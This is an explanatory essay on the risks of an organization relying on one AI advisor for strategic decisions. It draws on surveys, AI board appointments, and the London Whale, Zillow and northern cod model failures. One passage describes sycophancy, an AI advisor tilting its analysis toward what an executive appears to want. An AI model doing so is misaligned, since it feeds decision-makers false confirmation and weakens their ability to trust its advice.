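# Risks of relying on a single AI advisor for strategic decisions

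## What it means to hand strategic judgment to one AI advisor

An AI advisor is an AI model, with the instructions and data its owner gives it, that recommends or ranks courses of action for decision-makers. Companies, public bodies and at least one national cabinet now consult such advisors on investments, budgets and legislation. An organization relies on a single advisor when one model, or several copies or versions of it, supplies most of the analysis behind its decisions. This arrangement has advantages, but a mistake in the model can affect many decisions, often with nobody offering a second opinion.

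### What makes a decision strategic

A strategic decision commits large resources, is hard to reverse, and takes a long time to show results. Capgemini Research Institute's *Inside the C-Suite* (2026) defines it similarly and gives entering or leaving a market, major investments, and mergers and acquisitions as examples. A hypothetical example is a kitchen appliance maker with three factories, whose board must decide whether to close the oldest.

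Lenders and hospitals also use models to support judgments, but their experience is a poor guide to strategic decisions because they can check results sooner and across many more cases. A bank that scores loan applications makes thousands of similar decisions a year and finds out fairly soon which borrowers stopped paying. A biopsy can confirm or refute the reading of a medical scan within days. Lenders and hospitals can therefore measure how often their models are wrong and correct them. The appliance maker may close only one factory in a decade. It will take years to learn whether the closure was financially worthwhile, and by then exchange rates, competitors and probably the management will have changed too.

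A further difficulty is that the firm's own actions affect the outcome. Reading a scan does not alter the tumour, but a forecast that an old factory will lose money can lead the board to postpone maintenance and move the best engineers elsewhere, causing the factory to lose money. If the board closes the factory, nobody observes what it would have earned. Banks have a mild version of this problem, since they never see how rejected applicants would have repaid. They can approve a few doubtful applicants to find out, but a firm with only one old factory cannot run a similar test.

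### Degrees of handing over

*Beyond Black Boxes*, a study of AI systems designed for strategy work, places these systems on a spectrum from tool to copilot to autopilot. A tool helps on demand, a copilot shares the initiative with its user, and an autopilot has delegated authority to decide. A useful addition for organizations is a step just before autopilot, in which people still approve each decision but adopt the AI advisor's recommendation by default.

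In the factory case, the finance director uses the advisor as a tool if she asks it for a summary of the plant's costs and draws her own conclusions. It becomes a partner in the analysis if it proposes options nobody had listed, such as converting the plant to make spare parts, and she argues with it over the assumptions. Under adoption by default, the advisor's ranking goes into the board paper as the recommendation, and closure goes ahead unless someone objects. Under full delegation, the board would set a rule for closing plants, and the system would apply it without anyone approving each closure.

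The board votes whether the AI advisor is a partner or a default, so an organization chart will not show the difference. When the advisor is the default, the burden falls on anyone who objects to its recommendation. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, points out that executives can approve a commitment without adequately examining the analysis behind it. This was possible with analysts and consultants long before AI, but Hill argues that AI increases the speed and volume of such analysis and makes it easy to produce an explanation that appears complete.

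Formal authority is a poor guide to an AI advisor's influence for another reason. *AI as Strategist* (Gans, 2025) mathematically models how AI and human strategists get decisions carried out, through either control or influence. One result is that an AI strategist needs less formal authority where its analysis is strongest. If that is right, an AI advisor may settle a decision without having a vote, or have a vote and little influence.

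### How far organizations have gone

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 show that executives widely use AI to prepare decisions but very rarely let it make them. In IBM's *CEOs are Reshaping C-suite Roles for the AI Era* (2026), a survey of 2,000 chief executives and equivalent leaders, 64% said they were comfortable making major strategic decisions on AI-generated input. That figure measures comfort rather than use, and "input" could mean anything from a market summary to a recommendation. When Capgemini Research Institute surveyed 500 senior executives in August and September 2025, 17% used AI actively in strategic decisions and another 42% used it selectively. Only 1% thought AI could make some strategic decisions autonomously within three years. Firms delegate much more of their routine work. IBM's respondents reported that AI already makes, without human intervention, a quarter of the operational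 decisions that can be reduced to rules, and they expect it to make 48% by 2030.

Boards show the same pattern. Diligent Institute and Corporate Board Member's *A pulse check on AI in the boardroom* (2025) found that 66% of directors had used AI for board work. Half used generative AI to prepare for meetings, but only 13% used it for more advanced and strategic purposes such as predictive analysis. By June 2026 the share using generative AI had reached 82%, according to Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce*, a survey of 104 directors of US public companies. *AI in the Norwegian Boardroom* (Lang, Lien and Timmermans, 2026) found that about three in four respondents used AI at least experimentally. Among those users, 19% applied it to strategic scenario planning. Only 13% of all respondents were comfortable with AI as a decision-maker. The respondents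 were volunteers recruited through board networks, and the paper presents its adoption figures as an upper bound.

Cooper and Morrison (2026) give a more cautious picture in *How boards are using AI today*. Nearly half of public companies had not formally enabled AI for board activities, and most respondents did not know whether their directors used it. The results may differ partly because Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026) drew on members of the Society for Corporate Governance, a professional association, whereas the respondents to the American surveys were directors. Both pictures can be true if directors use tools that their companies have never approved, and 49% of directors in the June survey had heard of board members doing board work on consumer tools.

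A few organizations have gone further and given an AI system a board seat. In the best-documented case, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna (2025), presented SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) as a board member with voting rights. The system runs on a Kazakh language model, Alem LLM, and analyses board decisions going back to 2008. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, SKAI joined the board on 26 September 2025 and took part in six of the seven meetings held in the rest of that year. Its attendance is weak evidence of how much it influenced decisions. A draft Hong Kong listing document for the country's railway company, HKEXnews' *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, describes the appointment as a pilot, and Fergana News reported that some dismissed it as "a publicity stunt". The Hong Kong firm Deep Knowledge Ventures had already given an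 algorithm called VITAL a vote on investments in 2014.

In the Gulf, AI systems hold advisory seats. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle* reported in June 2025 that a National Artificial Intelligence System would advise the United Arab Emirates' cabinet and the boards of all federal entities and government companies from January 2026. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* now describes that role in the present tense. In September 2026 the cabinet launched a Cabinet AI Advisor. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government* explains that 32 specialised AI advisors assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each matter and present recommendations. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026)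 adds that the system links new topics to past cabinet decisions. The same meeting approved an AI-supported system for issuing cabinet decisions quickly. How closely ministers review what passes through that system will determine whether they keep treating the advisor as a partner or start accepting its recommendations by default.

Private investors have made similar appointments. Capgemini Research Institute describes AI board observers at two investment companies, IHC of Abu Dhabi and MGX, and a non-voting AI called Ada on the investment committee of the American firm General Atlantic. Ada draws on 45 years of deal data and agrees with the human team 80 to 90% of the time. They may agree because both are right, or because Ada has picked up the habits of the people whose deals it analyses.

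### One advisor under several names

A company can use several AI products and still have a single advisor if the products' judgments come from the same source. The appliance maker's finance team might use an assistant in its spreadsheet software, the personnel department a chatbot, and the directors an assistant in their board portal. If all of these call the same model, their separate reports in favour of closure carry little more information than one report would.

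The Samruk-Kazyna fund is deploying AI assistants in seven domains, including risk management, procurement, finance and investments, and plans to integrate them all into one assistant called SKAI. The Emirati case is harder to judge because the government did not name an underlying model in its announcement, so the number 32 does not show how many independent judgments ministers receive.

People who choose an AI advisor privately can still choose the same one. Lang and colleagues found that, among the Norwegian board members who named the AI tool they used, 91% named ChatGPT. Several directors might each consult it the evening before a meeting, arrive with matching views, and mistake this for independent agreement. Buying from different vendors does not guarantee independent advice, since, as Hill notes, different systems may reuse the same data or inherit the same framing of the question.

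### Three risks in the factory decision

Suppose the board asks its AI advisor how much the closure would save, and it answers €13 million a year. The true figure, which nobody knows yet, is €10 million. Asked again in fresh conversations, the advisor answers €12 million, €14 million and €13 million. The scatter among the answers is random error, which averaging many answers reduces. The €3 million gap between their average and the true figure is bias, which asking the same model again does not reduce. Research by Doshi and colleagues, cited in *Beyond Black Boxes*, found that single AI evaluations of strategy can be erratic and biased but that many AI judgments are reliable when combined. Combining judgments helps only to the extent that they err in different ways.

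The first risk is **repeated error**. Over the following years the firm asks the same advisor nine more questions, about a warehouse, a supplier, a product line and so on. If the advisor overstates all ten savings by €3 million a year, the firm ends up €30 million a year short of its plan. If the errors were typically the same size but independent, some high and some low, they would partly cancel, and the total would typically be off by about €9.5 million a year (3 × √10). Errors are correlated when two judgments tend to be wrong on the same cases and in the same direction. Correlated error also makes checks less reliable. If an auditor tests the €13 million figure with another copy of the same model, it will probably pass.

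**Lost disagreement** is harder to see in the accounts. The manager of the old factory knows that it makes a heating element which the other two plants cannot produce without new tooling. She may not challenge a forty-page analysis that favours closure, because she cannot point to the line that is wrong. If she does object, her objection may enter the analysis as an assumption ("tooling transfers within six months"), be reduced to a phrase in the summary and be left out of the board's slides. Hill calls this qualification attrition and argues that it can happen even when every person and system involved does a competent job. Hill offers this as a theory and does not measure how often it happens. In some firms the manager may never get the chance to object. Smith Business Insight's *Do Chatbots Expand or Narrow Leaders’ Perspectives?* describes executives who use chatbots to supplement, and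 sometimes replace, advice from trusted associates.

The remaining risk is **excess confidence**. The advisor might give a 90% probability that closing the factory will pay for itself within three years. An advisor is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so about nine in ten of the outcomes it rates at 90% should occur. The result at one factory can't show whether the advisor is well calibrated, because a failed closure may have been the one in ten.

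Using an AI advisor can also make people overconfident. *Beyond Black Boxes* randomly assigned 976 managers to work on a strategic problem alone, with the general-purpose model GPT-4o, or with a specialised system of three AI assistants. Both AI groups became more confident than the managers who worked alone. On average, GPT-4o modestly improved the quality of managers' reasoning. The specialised system did not, although experienced managers did better with it and without inflated confidence. Highly educated participants grew more confident without producing better strategies. GPT-4o is well behind current models, so the quality results may understate what managers would gain today, but it is less clear that a better model would fix the overconfidence.

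Sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to shift its answer toward what the user seems to want, makes this worse. A chief executive who writes "we are planning to close the plant, please check my reasoning" may get a stronger case for closure than one who asks neutrally, and then take it for outside confirmation. In Capgemini Research Institute's survey, 56% of executives go back to the system when it contradicts them, either to share their reasoning and work toward a better decision or to have it rerun the analysis. Only 1% simply follow its recommendation. Going back is sensible only if the system weighs the new reasons instead of simply agreeing with them.

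### The case for one advisor

A single advisor can still be a reasonable choice. If an organization keeps the model version and instructions fixed, it can have the factory in March and the warehouse in October assessed on much the same criteria, whoever writes the board paper. A single system also requires only one contract and one round of training. Nobody has to spend a week reconciling conflicting reports, which matters to the appliance maker because its best workers are looking for other jobs while it deliberates. Where one model is clearly the most accurate available, adding weaker ones may make the advice worse. Hill worries about unexamined analysis but grants that a single well-supported analysis may be easier to inspect than a chain of many contributions.

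Survey evidence supports the security argument. Lang and colleagues found that 46% of board members with paid individual AI subscriptions shared strategic information with their tools, compared with 18% of those using free versions. Users of enterprise systems shared almost as much, at 42%, but individual subscriptions are among the tools least likely to undergo a security assessment. Secure, board-approved tools ranked first among the things that would make respondents more comfortable using AI. Samruk-Kazyna runs SKAI in a closed system on a supercomputer inside Kazakhstan to keep its information in the country, which would be difficult to arrange if board members used personal chatbot accounts.

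A single system is also easier to test, as banks test their lending models, and easier to fix. If the appliance maker discovers that its advisor overstates the savings from closures, it can correct one set of instructions and review every decision that relied on those estimates. If it had used half a dozen chatbots without keeping records, it could not identify which decisions to review.

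## How organizations were misled by one model before chatbots

Banks, companies and governments relied on single models for large decisions long before chatbots existed. Three of these decisions went badly enough that investigators, litigants or scientists reconstructed them in detail: JPMorgan Chase's derivatives losses in 2012, the house-buying business that the American property website Zillow closed in 2021, and Canada's management of northern cod up to 1992. The models produced figures rather than written advice. They estimated how much a bank could lose, what a house would sell for or how many fish were in the sea, and people used those estimates to decide how much to risk, pay or catch.

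### The London Whale

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. One of its portfolios held credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default on their debts. Bruno Iksil, a trader in London, took positions so large that rivals nicknamed him the London Whale. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) that the portfolio's net size grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012.

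The bank limited such trading partly through value-at-risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose over a set period on all but its worst days. A portfolio with a one-day VaR of $100 million at 95% confidence should lose more than $100 million on about one trading day in twenty. VaR doesn't measure how much more. One common method takes the price changes from each of the last 500 trading days, calculates how they would affect today's portfolio, and ranks the results from worst to best. The 25th worst loss is the VaR at 95% confidence. A method that halves the measured price movements therefore also halves the VaR.

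In January 2012 the investment office exceeded its own VaR limit and pushed the whole bank over its limit for four days. Senior managers temporarily raised the bank's limit instead of bringing the figure down by selling some of the positions. On 30 January the office switched to a new VaR model it had been developing. Its reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, although the portfolio was no smaller. With room under the limit again, the traders kept adding to their positions.

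The new model ran on a chain of spreadsheets, and staff copied figures from one to the next by hand. Its developer was a mathematician who, according to the bank's management task force, had never built a VaR model before. *The Importance of Excel* (Kwak, 2013) draws on the task force's report to describe the most striking error. To measure how far a rate had moved, the spreadsheet should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates. But it "divided by their sum instead of their average", which halved the result. For example, if a rate rises from 100 to 110, dividing the change by the average, 105, gives a movement of 9.5%, while dividing by the sum, 210, gives 4.8%.

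A separate flaw also understated risk. Some of the contracts rarely traded, and the model carried their prices over unchanged from one day to the next, which made them look less volatile than they were. The task force could not establish how much of the fall in VaR came from the errors. Some of it was intended, as an internal message had forecast a 44% reduction before the switch. That forecast should have caused concern, because a method that nearly halves a bank's measured risk needs a better justification than one that leaves it unchanged.

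Several people had doubts. The bank's Model Review Group noticed the manual copying and the stale prices, and approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate it and fix the pricing, but nobody automated it. Project Finance International's *JPMorgan flaws should ring alarms everywhere* adds that someone elsewhere in the bank spotted an error in the office's VaR calculation. Iksil wrote in January that the size of the positions was becoming "scarier and scarier", but he kept trading.

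One of the bank's other risk measures, the comprehensive risk measure, estimated what the portfolio could lose in an extremely bad year. In late February it came out at about $6.3 billion. The office's chief market risk officer dismissed the new figures as "garbage", partly because they were two to three times the earlier ones. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and warning levels between January and April. *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C* (Metrick, 2019) recounts that traders and managers disregarded several of these signals until 23 March, when the head of the office, Ina Drew, learned that another limit had been breached and ordered trading in the portfolio to stop.

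The portfolio lost $6.2 billion in 2012, very close to the figure the risk officer had dismissed. The match is mostly luck, because the measure described a one-in-a-thousand year and did not forecast the likely result. The measure was useful because it showed how fast the risk had risen. The VaR figure also misled people outside the bank. In April JPMorgan reported an average first-quarter VaR of $67 million for the office. In May, after returning to the old model, it corrected this to $129 million.

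Drew described one day's losses as an eight-standard-deviation event. Project Finance International points out that such a day would come once in several trillion years if daily results followed a bell curve. A risk manager who hears that a loss was that unlikely should conclude that the model is wrong.

A simple test, counting the days on which losses exceeded the VaR, would have exposed the problem within weeks. Suppose the true figure is twice the reported one and daily results follow a bell curve. Losses will then exceed the reported VaR on about one day in five, so sixty trading days should include around twelve such days instead of three. The task force found that the reviewers had asked for only limited testing of this kind and had not examined the results closely enough.

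Even this test depends on accurate data. By March the traders were valuing their positions at the favourable end of the market's price range, which hid part of the losses, and the bank later cut its reported first-quarter profit by $459 million. Running the old and new models side by side would have been a more reliable check. Both would have used the same doubtful prices, but someone would have had to explain why one model's result was half the other's, and calculating a single row by hand would have revealed the wrong divisor.

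Kwak argues that the direction of the error explains why it survived. If the spreadsheet had doubled the measured movements, VaR would have risen, and the traders, left with less room to trade, would have checked the formulas to find out why. Mistakes that let people do what they already want get less scrutiny. If so, the errors that survive at a bank will tend to understate risk, even if its modellers err equally often in both directions.

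JPMorgan Chase's remedies focused on who is told about its models. Its *Form 8-K* (2013) lists the board committee's recommendations, including more systematic reporting to directors on model approval and on breaches of significant limits, and clearer expectations about the independence of risk staff. The board also cut the chief executive's pay for the year from $23 million to $11.5 million.

### Zillow Offers

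Zillow is best known for the Zestimate, its published estimate of what a house is worth. In 2018 it launched Zillow Offers, a service that bought houses, made light repairs and resold them. Owners received a quick cash offer, and Zillow hoped to earn a fee and a small margin. Its pricing model had to predict the resale price several months ahead, which is harder than estimating what a house is worth today, as the Zestimate does. The company staked billions of dollars on those predictions and aimed to buy 5,000 houses a month.

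In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 houses and sold 3,032, leaving it with 9,790. On 18 October it paused new purchases and blamed a backlog of repairs and closings. On 2 November it announced that it would shut its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down the value of its houses by $304 million, or about $31,000 for each one it held. The home-buying business lost about $881 million in 2021.

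The company and its shareholders explain the loss differently. In his letter to shareholders, chief executive Rich Barton blamed "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices", which he said "far exceeds what we anticipated". By his account, the model was not good enough, and management stopped when it found this out.

Investors suing Zillow allege that its managers overrode the pricing model. Their lawyers' summary of the case, Kessler Topaz Meltzer & Check's *Zillow Group, Inc*, calls the home-buying business a "reckless and undisclosed bet". According to the investors, Zillow originally set its offers using both an algorithm and the judgment of specialised pricing analysts. They say that by early 2021 it was falling behind its competitors, and executives had decided that the model was pricing houses too low for the company to reach its targets. The executives then started Project Ketchup,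 which added systematic "overlays" to the algorithm's prices to make offers more attractive. The investors say that Zillow meanwhile told the market it had improved its model.

These remain allegations. A federal judge let the investors sue as a group in August 2024, and an appeals panel upheld that ruling. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-SEC Officials Urge Rehearing of Upheld Zillow Investor Class* (2025) reports that former securities regulators and law professors thought the panel had applied the wrong test. In January 2026 the appeals court refused to rehear the case, and Zillow then petitioned the Supreme Court. These rulings concern whether the investors can sue together and don't settle whether executives overrode the prices or misled anyone. The trial is due in September 2027, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*.

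The pricing analysts had the most relevant contrary knowledge. If the investors are right, the overlays reduced the analysts' influence just as the company was buying fastest. Even so, the analysts' prices might not have avoided the loss. A fair test would compare each house's eventual sale price with the algorithm's price, the analyst's price and the overlaid price. A trial might produce those figures.

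Even with an unbiased model, Zillow would also have overpaid for houses, because owners know their houses' condition and choose which offers to accept. For example, if many houses are worth $400,000 each and the model offers $380,000 for half of them and $420,000 for the other half, its average offer is exactly right. But if owners accept one in five of the low offers and three in five of the high ones, then for every 100 offers at each price, Zillow buys 20 houses at $380,000 and 60 at $420,000. It pays an average of $410,000, which is $10,000 too much per house. Testing the model on all houses would miss this, so Zillow had to test it on the houses it actually bought.

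To check its price predictions, Zillow needed to compare predicted and actual resale prices for each month's purchases, and hold back buying until enough results had come in. It was buying three houses for every one it sold, so it made most of its purchases before it could learn from the results. Buying more slowly would have meant losing market share, which Zillow was trying to gain.

Zillow's larger rival Opendoor bought more than 15,000 houses in the same quarter and reported a gross profit of about $200 million, which suggests that Zillow's losses were avoidable in the mid-2021 market. But Opendoor lost about $1.4 billion in 2022, when rising interest rates hit the housing market, so its record does little to show that buying and reselling houses is a sound business.

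### Northern cod

Northern cod live off Labrador and north-eastern Newfoundland. Canada took control of most of the fishery in 1977, when it extended its fishing limits to 200 nautical miles. Scientists at the Department of Fisheries and Oceans then estimated the stock every year, and the minister used their advice to set a quota. The policy was to catch about a fifth of the fishable cod each year, which would have let the stock grow.

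Nobody can count cod directly, so the scientists reconstructed the size of the population from the catch, with a method called virtual population analysis. Suppose boats catch 20 million six-year-old cod in a year. If that was a fifth of all the six-year-olds, there were 100 million at the start of the year, but if it was half, there were only 40 million. As boats catch the rest of that generation over the following years, scientists can work out fairly well how large it was. For the current year, which matters most for the quota, they need evidence from outside the model about what share of the fish the boats are taking.

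The harm from overestimating a fish stock compounds. If scientists believe there are 100 million fish, a quota of a fifth allows boats to take 20 million. If there are really 40 million, the same catch removes half of them, and the stock shrinks while officials believe they are fishing cautiously.

The outside evidence came from the department's research surveys and the catch rates of commercial trawlers. The surveys were erratic from year to year. The catch rates looked steadier and more encouraging because, as cod became scarcer, they crowded into fewer places, and captains with better equipment went straight to them. A trawler could therefore fill its nets as quickly as before while the total number of fish fell. *What Can Be Learned from the Collapse of a Renewable Resource?* (Hutchings and Myers, 1994) attributed the collapse to overfishing and rejected cold water as the cause. Other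 researchers give the cold conditions of the early 1990s a larger share of the blame.

Quotas stood at about 266,000 tonnes a year in the mid-1980s. By then, inshore fishers, who worked near the coast from small boats with traps and nets, were reporting poor catches and smaller fish. The department had reasons to doubt this evidence. The number of cod that came inshore to feed each summer depended partly on water temperature, so catches near the coast could be poor even when the stock was healthy. The fishers also kept few records of how much effort each catch had taken. But the department judged the flaws in their evidence more harshly than those in the trawler data, which went into the model as numbers.

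The Newfoundland Inshore Fisheries Association then commissioned a report from three biologists at Memorial University, Keats, Steele and Green, who found in 1986 that the department had been overestimating the stock and underestimating how hard boats were fishing it. The government responded with a review led by the American fisheries scientist Dayton Alverson. In 1987 his group accepted that boats had been catching more than the target share, but it still believed that the stock had grown since 1977 and attributed the poor inshore catches largely to the environment.

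By early 1989 the department's scientists had changed their minds. Using new survey results, they calculated that a quota of about 125,000 tonnes would meet the target, less than half the catch then allowed. The minister, facing the closure of fish plants in towns with little other work, set the quota at 235,000 tonnes. In 1990 an independent panel under Leslie Harris, the president of Memorial University, concluded that scientists had been "lulled by false data signals" and had put too much confidence in their predictions. The panel called for sharp cuts, but the quota came down slowly, to about 190,000 tonnes in 1991.

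On 2 July 1992 the Canadian government closed the northern cod fishery. The closure put tens of thousands of fishers and plant workers out of work, and the government spent billions of dollars supporting people in the wider fishing industry. By the mid-1990s the stock had fallen to roughly 1% of its size in the early 1960s. The government had first announced the closure as a two-year measure, but it lasted until June 2024, when the fisheries minister allowed a catch of 18,000 tonnes after scientists had revised the assessment model.

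The department could have found its error by comparing its own annual assessments. Each one re-estimated the stock in earlier years, and the new estimates kept coming out lower than the ones ministers had used to set quotas. Random errors would have produced revisions in both directions, so a run of downward revisions is evidence of bias, and a cautious adviser would have lowered the current estimate accordingly. Fisheries scientists now make this comparison routinely. *Lessons for Stock Assessment from the Northern Cod Collapse* (Walters and Maguire, 1996) adds that optimistic long-range forecasts can do damage well before anyone sets a particular quota, because they encourage companies to build more boats and plants than the fish can support. Those investments then become an argument against cutting the catch.

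Scientists still disagree about whether the department suppressed doubts. *Is Scientific Inquiry Incompatible with Government Information Control?* (Hutchings, Walters and Haedrich, 1997) accused it of playing down uncertainty and discouraging staff from contradicting official positions. Department officials rejected the charge in a reply published the same year and defended their system of scientific review. Both sides can cite the 1989 advice, because the department's scientists did report a much smaller stock to the minister, but some three years after outsiders had reached a similar conclusion from largely the same data.

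### Whether the model failed or managers bent it

In the cod case, the model was wrong until about 1988, and ministers mostly followed it. From 1989 the estimate was much closer to the truth, but the minister set a quota nearly twice as large as it supported. A better model would therefore have helped a great deal in 1985 but very little in 1990.

At JPMorgan, the model's errors are harder to separate from the office's wish for a lower risk estimate. The spreadsheet errors were real, and nobody has shown that the developer made them deliberately. But the office got the lower estimate it wanted just as it had run out of room to trade. Without falsifying anything, managers only had to examine a welcome result less carefully than an unwelcome one, and call the other risk measure garbage without checking whether it was. The interpretation of Zillow's case depends on the trial. If the investors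 prove their account, the model's output was closer to inconvenient than misleading.

An organization should know which of these problems it is facing, because the remedies differ. Testing a model can find a wrong divisor or a biased stock estimate, but not an executive who adds a few percent to every offer afterwards. To catch that, someone has to record the model's original answer and each change to it, including who made the change and why.

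Most of the dissenters look wise now, but their evidence at the time varied in quality. JPMorgan's model reviewers had the strongest evidence. They had found specific defects in a spreadsheet, and a colleague could have confirmed those defects in an afternoon. Their findings were accepted, but they let the model go into use before the defects were fixed. Iksil's warnings deserve less credit because he had built the positions and kept enlarging them.

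The inshore fishers were right about the direction, but their evidence was weak. Their catches recovered in the late 1980s and in 1990 reached their highest level in years, partly because they were setting more nets. A department that had simply replaced trawler catch rates with inshore catches would have been reassured two years before the closure. Keats and his colleagues made a better case by turning the fishers' suspicion into a claim about the assessment, which the department could test against its own figures.

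This suggests asking of any objection, before the outcome is known, whether someone could check it now with information the organization already has. The reviewers' and biologists' objections could be checked this way. So could the factory manager's in the earlier example, because an engineer can quickly establish whether the other two plants can make her heating element. A feeling that the positions are frightening can't be checked this way, though it may be a good reason to start looking.

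Errors in these older models were easier to trace than errors in an AI advisor. The London Whale's spreadsheet had a wrong formula in one cell, and once someone opened that cell, the dispute was over. When an AI advisor overstates the savings from closing a factory, there is usually no single faulty formula to find. It can also give a fluent explanation for its figure, which a VaR model could not. Reviewers therefore have to rely more on comparing its past answers with results and less on examining how it works.

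### Why a list of failures proves little about models

The cases here were all investigated because they ended badly, so they don't show that models make worse decisions than people. Suppose that 1,000 strategic decisions are based on a model and 1,000 comparable ones on managers' judgment, and that 5% of the model-led decisions and 10% of the others end in disaster. There would be 50 model-led disasters to investigate, even though using models had halved the rate of disaster. To compare the two approaches, a researcher also needs to know about the 950 model-led decisions that did not end in disaster and the 100 disasters that involved no model.

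Model failures are also easier to reconstruct than failures of human judgment. A model leaves formulas, inputs and dated outputs, so investigators can identify the wrong divisor eleven months later. An executive who buys a competitor on instinct leaves little to examine, so investigators blame the market or the executive's character. Court records, which now include some decisions led by chatbots, also underrepresent profitable decisions, because shareholders rarely sue over a decision that made them money.

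The same selection makes dissenters look more reliable than they are, because inquiries examine failures, not profitable investments that an analyst wrongly opposed. Large decisions nearly always worry somebody, and investigators with access to thousands of emails will usually find that person. If they could find an objector in 95% of all large decisions, good and bad alike, the chance of finding one in each of three disasters would be about 86% (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). Finding a dissenter in every case here is therefore weak evidence that dissenters are usually right.

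A proper comparison of models with people scores both on the same decisions, including the successes, as research on statistical and expert judgment has done for decades. Case histories are better for showing how particular people missed a particular mistake. They also allow some comparisons within each case, and the ones here do not favour intuition over models. JPMorgan's old VaR model gave about twice the figure of the new one. The comprehensive risk measure, also a model, was giving a warning in February. In Canada, the government's own scientists were persuaded in 1989 by survey data and a revised assessment, after several years in which the fishers' reports had not persuaded them. In each of these organizations, the contradicting evidence that was easiest to check was another calculation, and the people in charge already had that calculation, or the data for it, while there was still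 time to act.

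## Choosing which decisions to put to an AI advisor

Psychologists compared experts with formulas on the same cases long before AI advisors were available. Their results mostly favour the formulas, but under conditions that many strategic decisions do not meet. Newer experiments use AI models in place of formulas, and their results vary sharply with the kind of question researchers asked.

### Formulas against experts

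In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies in which experts and statistical rules had predicted the same outcomes, such as students' grades or whether released prisoners would reoffend. The rules did at least as well as the experts in nearly all of them. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues gathered 136 such comparisons and found the rules about 10% more accurate on average. Many comparisons were roughly tied, and the experts did substantially better in only 6 to 16% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis.

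Many of these rules were crude; one rule might add a school grade to a test score and ignore everything else. They did well largely because they treat the same evidence the same way every time, which people don't. If an investor rates a set of business plans in March and again in June, after forgetting her first ratings, she will change many of them. If the two sets of ratings correlate at 0.6, her inconsistency alone reduces the correlation between her ratings and the eventual results to about 77% (√0.6) of what it would be if she applied her views consistently.

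A rule of this kind needs a clearly defined outcome and many past cases in which that outcome is known. New cases must resemble the past ones, and the same information must be available for each. Lending decisions easily meet these conditions, but the decision to close the appliance maker's oldest factory meets almost none of them.

Meehl also described when to ignore a formula. In his example, a formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but a colleague knows that he has just broken his leg. The colleague should trust what she knows, because broken legs are too rare for the formula to include. The heating element that only the old factory can make is the same kind of fact. But people who are allowed to overrule a formula tend to find too many exceptions, and the bad ones can reduce accuracy more than the good ones improve it.

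An AI advisor has some of the rules' consistency if its version and instructions stay fixed. But it has not been fitted to a table of past factory closures, and nobody can look up how much weight it gives each fact. The older research is therefore a reason to test AI advisors against experts, but it cannot replace those tests.

### A tournament on live ventures

Such a test is easy to spoil, because the answers may be in a model's training data. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, avoided this by using ventures whose results did not exist yet. In autumn 2025 they selected 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on Kickstarter, a website where the public funds products before they are made. All 30 had launched after the training data of every model in the study ended.

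GPT-5 condensed each project's page into about 500 words, leaving out the project's name, the website and the money raised so far. Nineteen models then compared every pair of the 30 projects in both orders, making 870 comparisons per model. The models came from OpenAI (the GPT-5 family), Google (Gemini 2.5 and Gemma 3), Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5), xAI (Grok 4), DeepSeek (version 3.2) and Meta (Llama 3.1). In each comparison, the model wrote a short analysis and named the project it expected to raise more money. Each model's ranking ordered the projects by number of wins.

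The human predictions came from 346 managers recruited online and three investors with MBA training. Each manager made three comparisons, and the researchers pooled all the comparisons into a single ranking. Each investor ranked all 30 projects on paper and on camera, without AI or a search engine. The researchers deposited all the predictions in a public archive before the results were known.

Each ranking's score is its correlation with the order of the projects by money finally raised. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores 0 on average. The score is 1 − 6Σd²/(n³ − n), where n is the number of projects and d is how many places a project landed from its true position. With n = 30, the score also gives the typical misplacement, measured as the root mean square of d. The last column of the table shows the money raised by an evaluator's top five picks as a share of the total raised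 by the five most successful projects.

| Evaluator | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Typical misplacement | Share of top-five money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% | 6 places | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 9 places | 50% |
| 346 managers, pooled | 0.19 | 56% | 11 places | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | 12 places | under 50% |
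| Random order | 0 | 50% | 12 places | 19% |

The best model's lead over the managers is very unlikely to be luck (p = 0.001). Its lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063), and the comparison slightly favors the models, because the top scorer among nineteen has usually had more luck than the top scorer among three. But most of the GPT-5 family scored between 0.67 and 0.71, so Gemini's result was not a fluke.

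The managers do much better when the measure is money. Two products, a modular vacuum cleaner and a ring for controlling a computer, brought in 78% of the top five's total, so the last column mostly depends on whether an evaluator identified both. The managers did, while the best investor missed one. A venture fund would care more about finding the biggest earners than about ranking the failures correctly.

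Adding people's rankings to the best model's did not help. Averaging the best investor's ranking with Gemini's gave 0.67, below Gemini's own score, and every larger panel also scored below Gemini alone, because the weaker rankings diluted the strongest and the models made many of the same errors. Gemini paired with GPT-5 Mini reached 0.77, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. Csaszar and colleagues warn of an "augmentation trap", in which a firm makes worse decisions by adding a human check to a model that performs better than the human. But they averaged finished rankings, so the warning doesn't cover people and models that discuss a case before either has decided.

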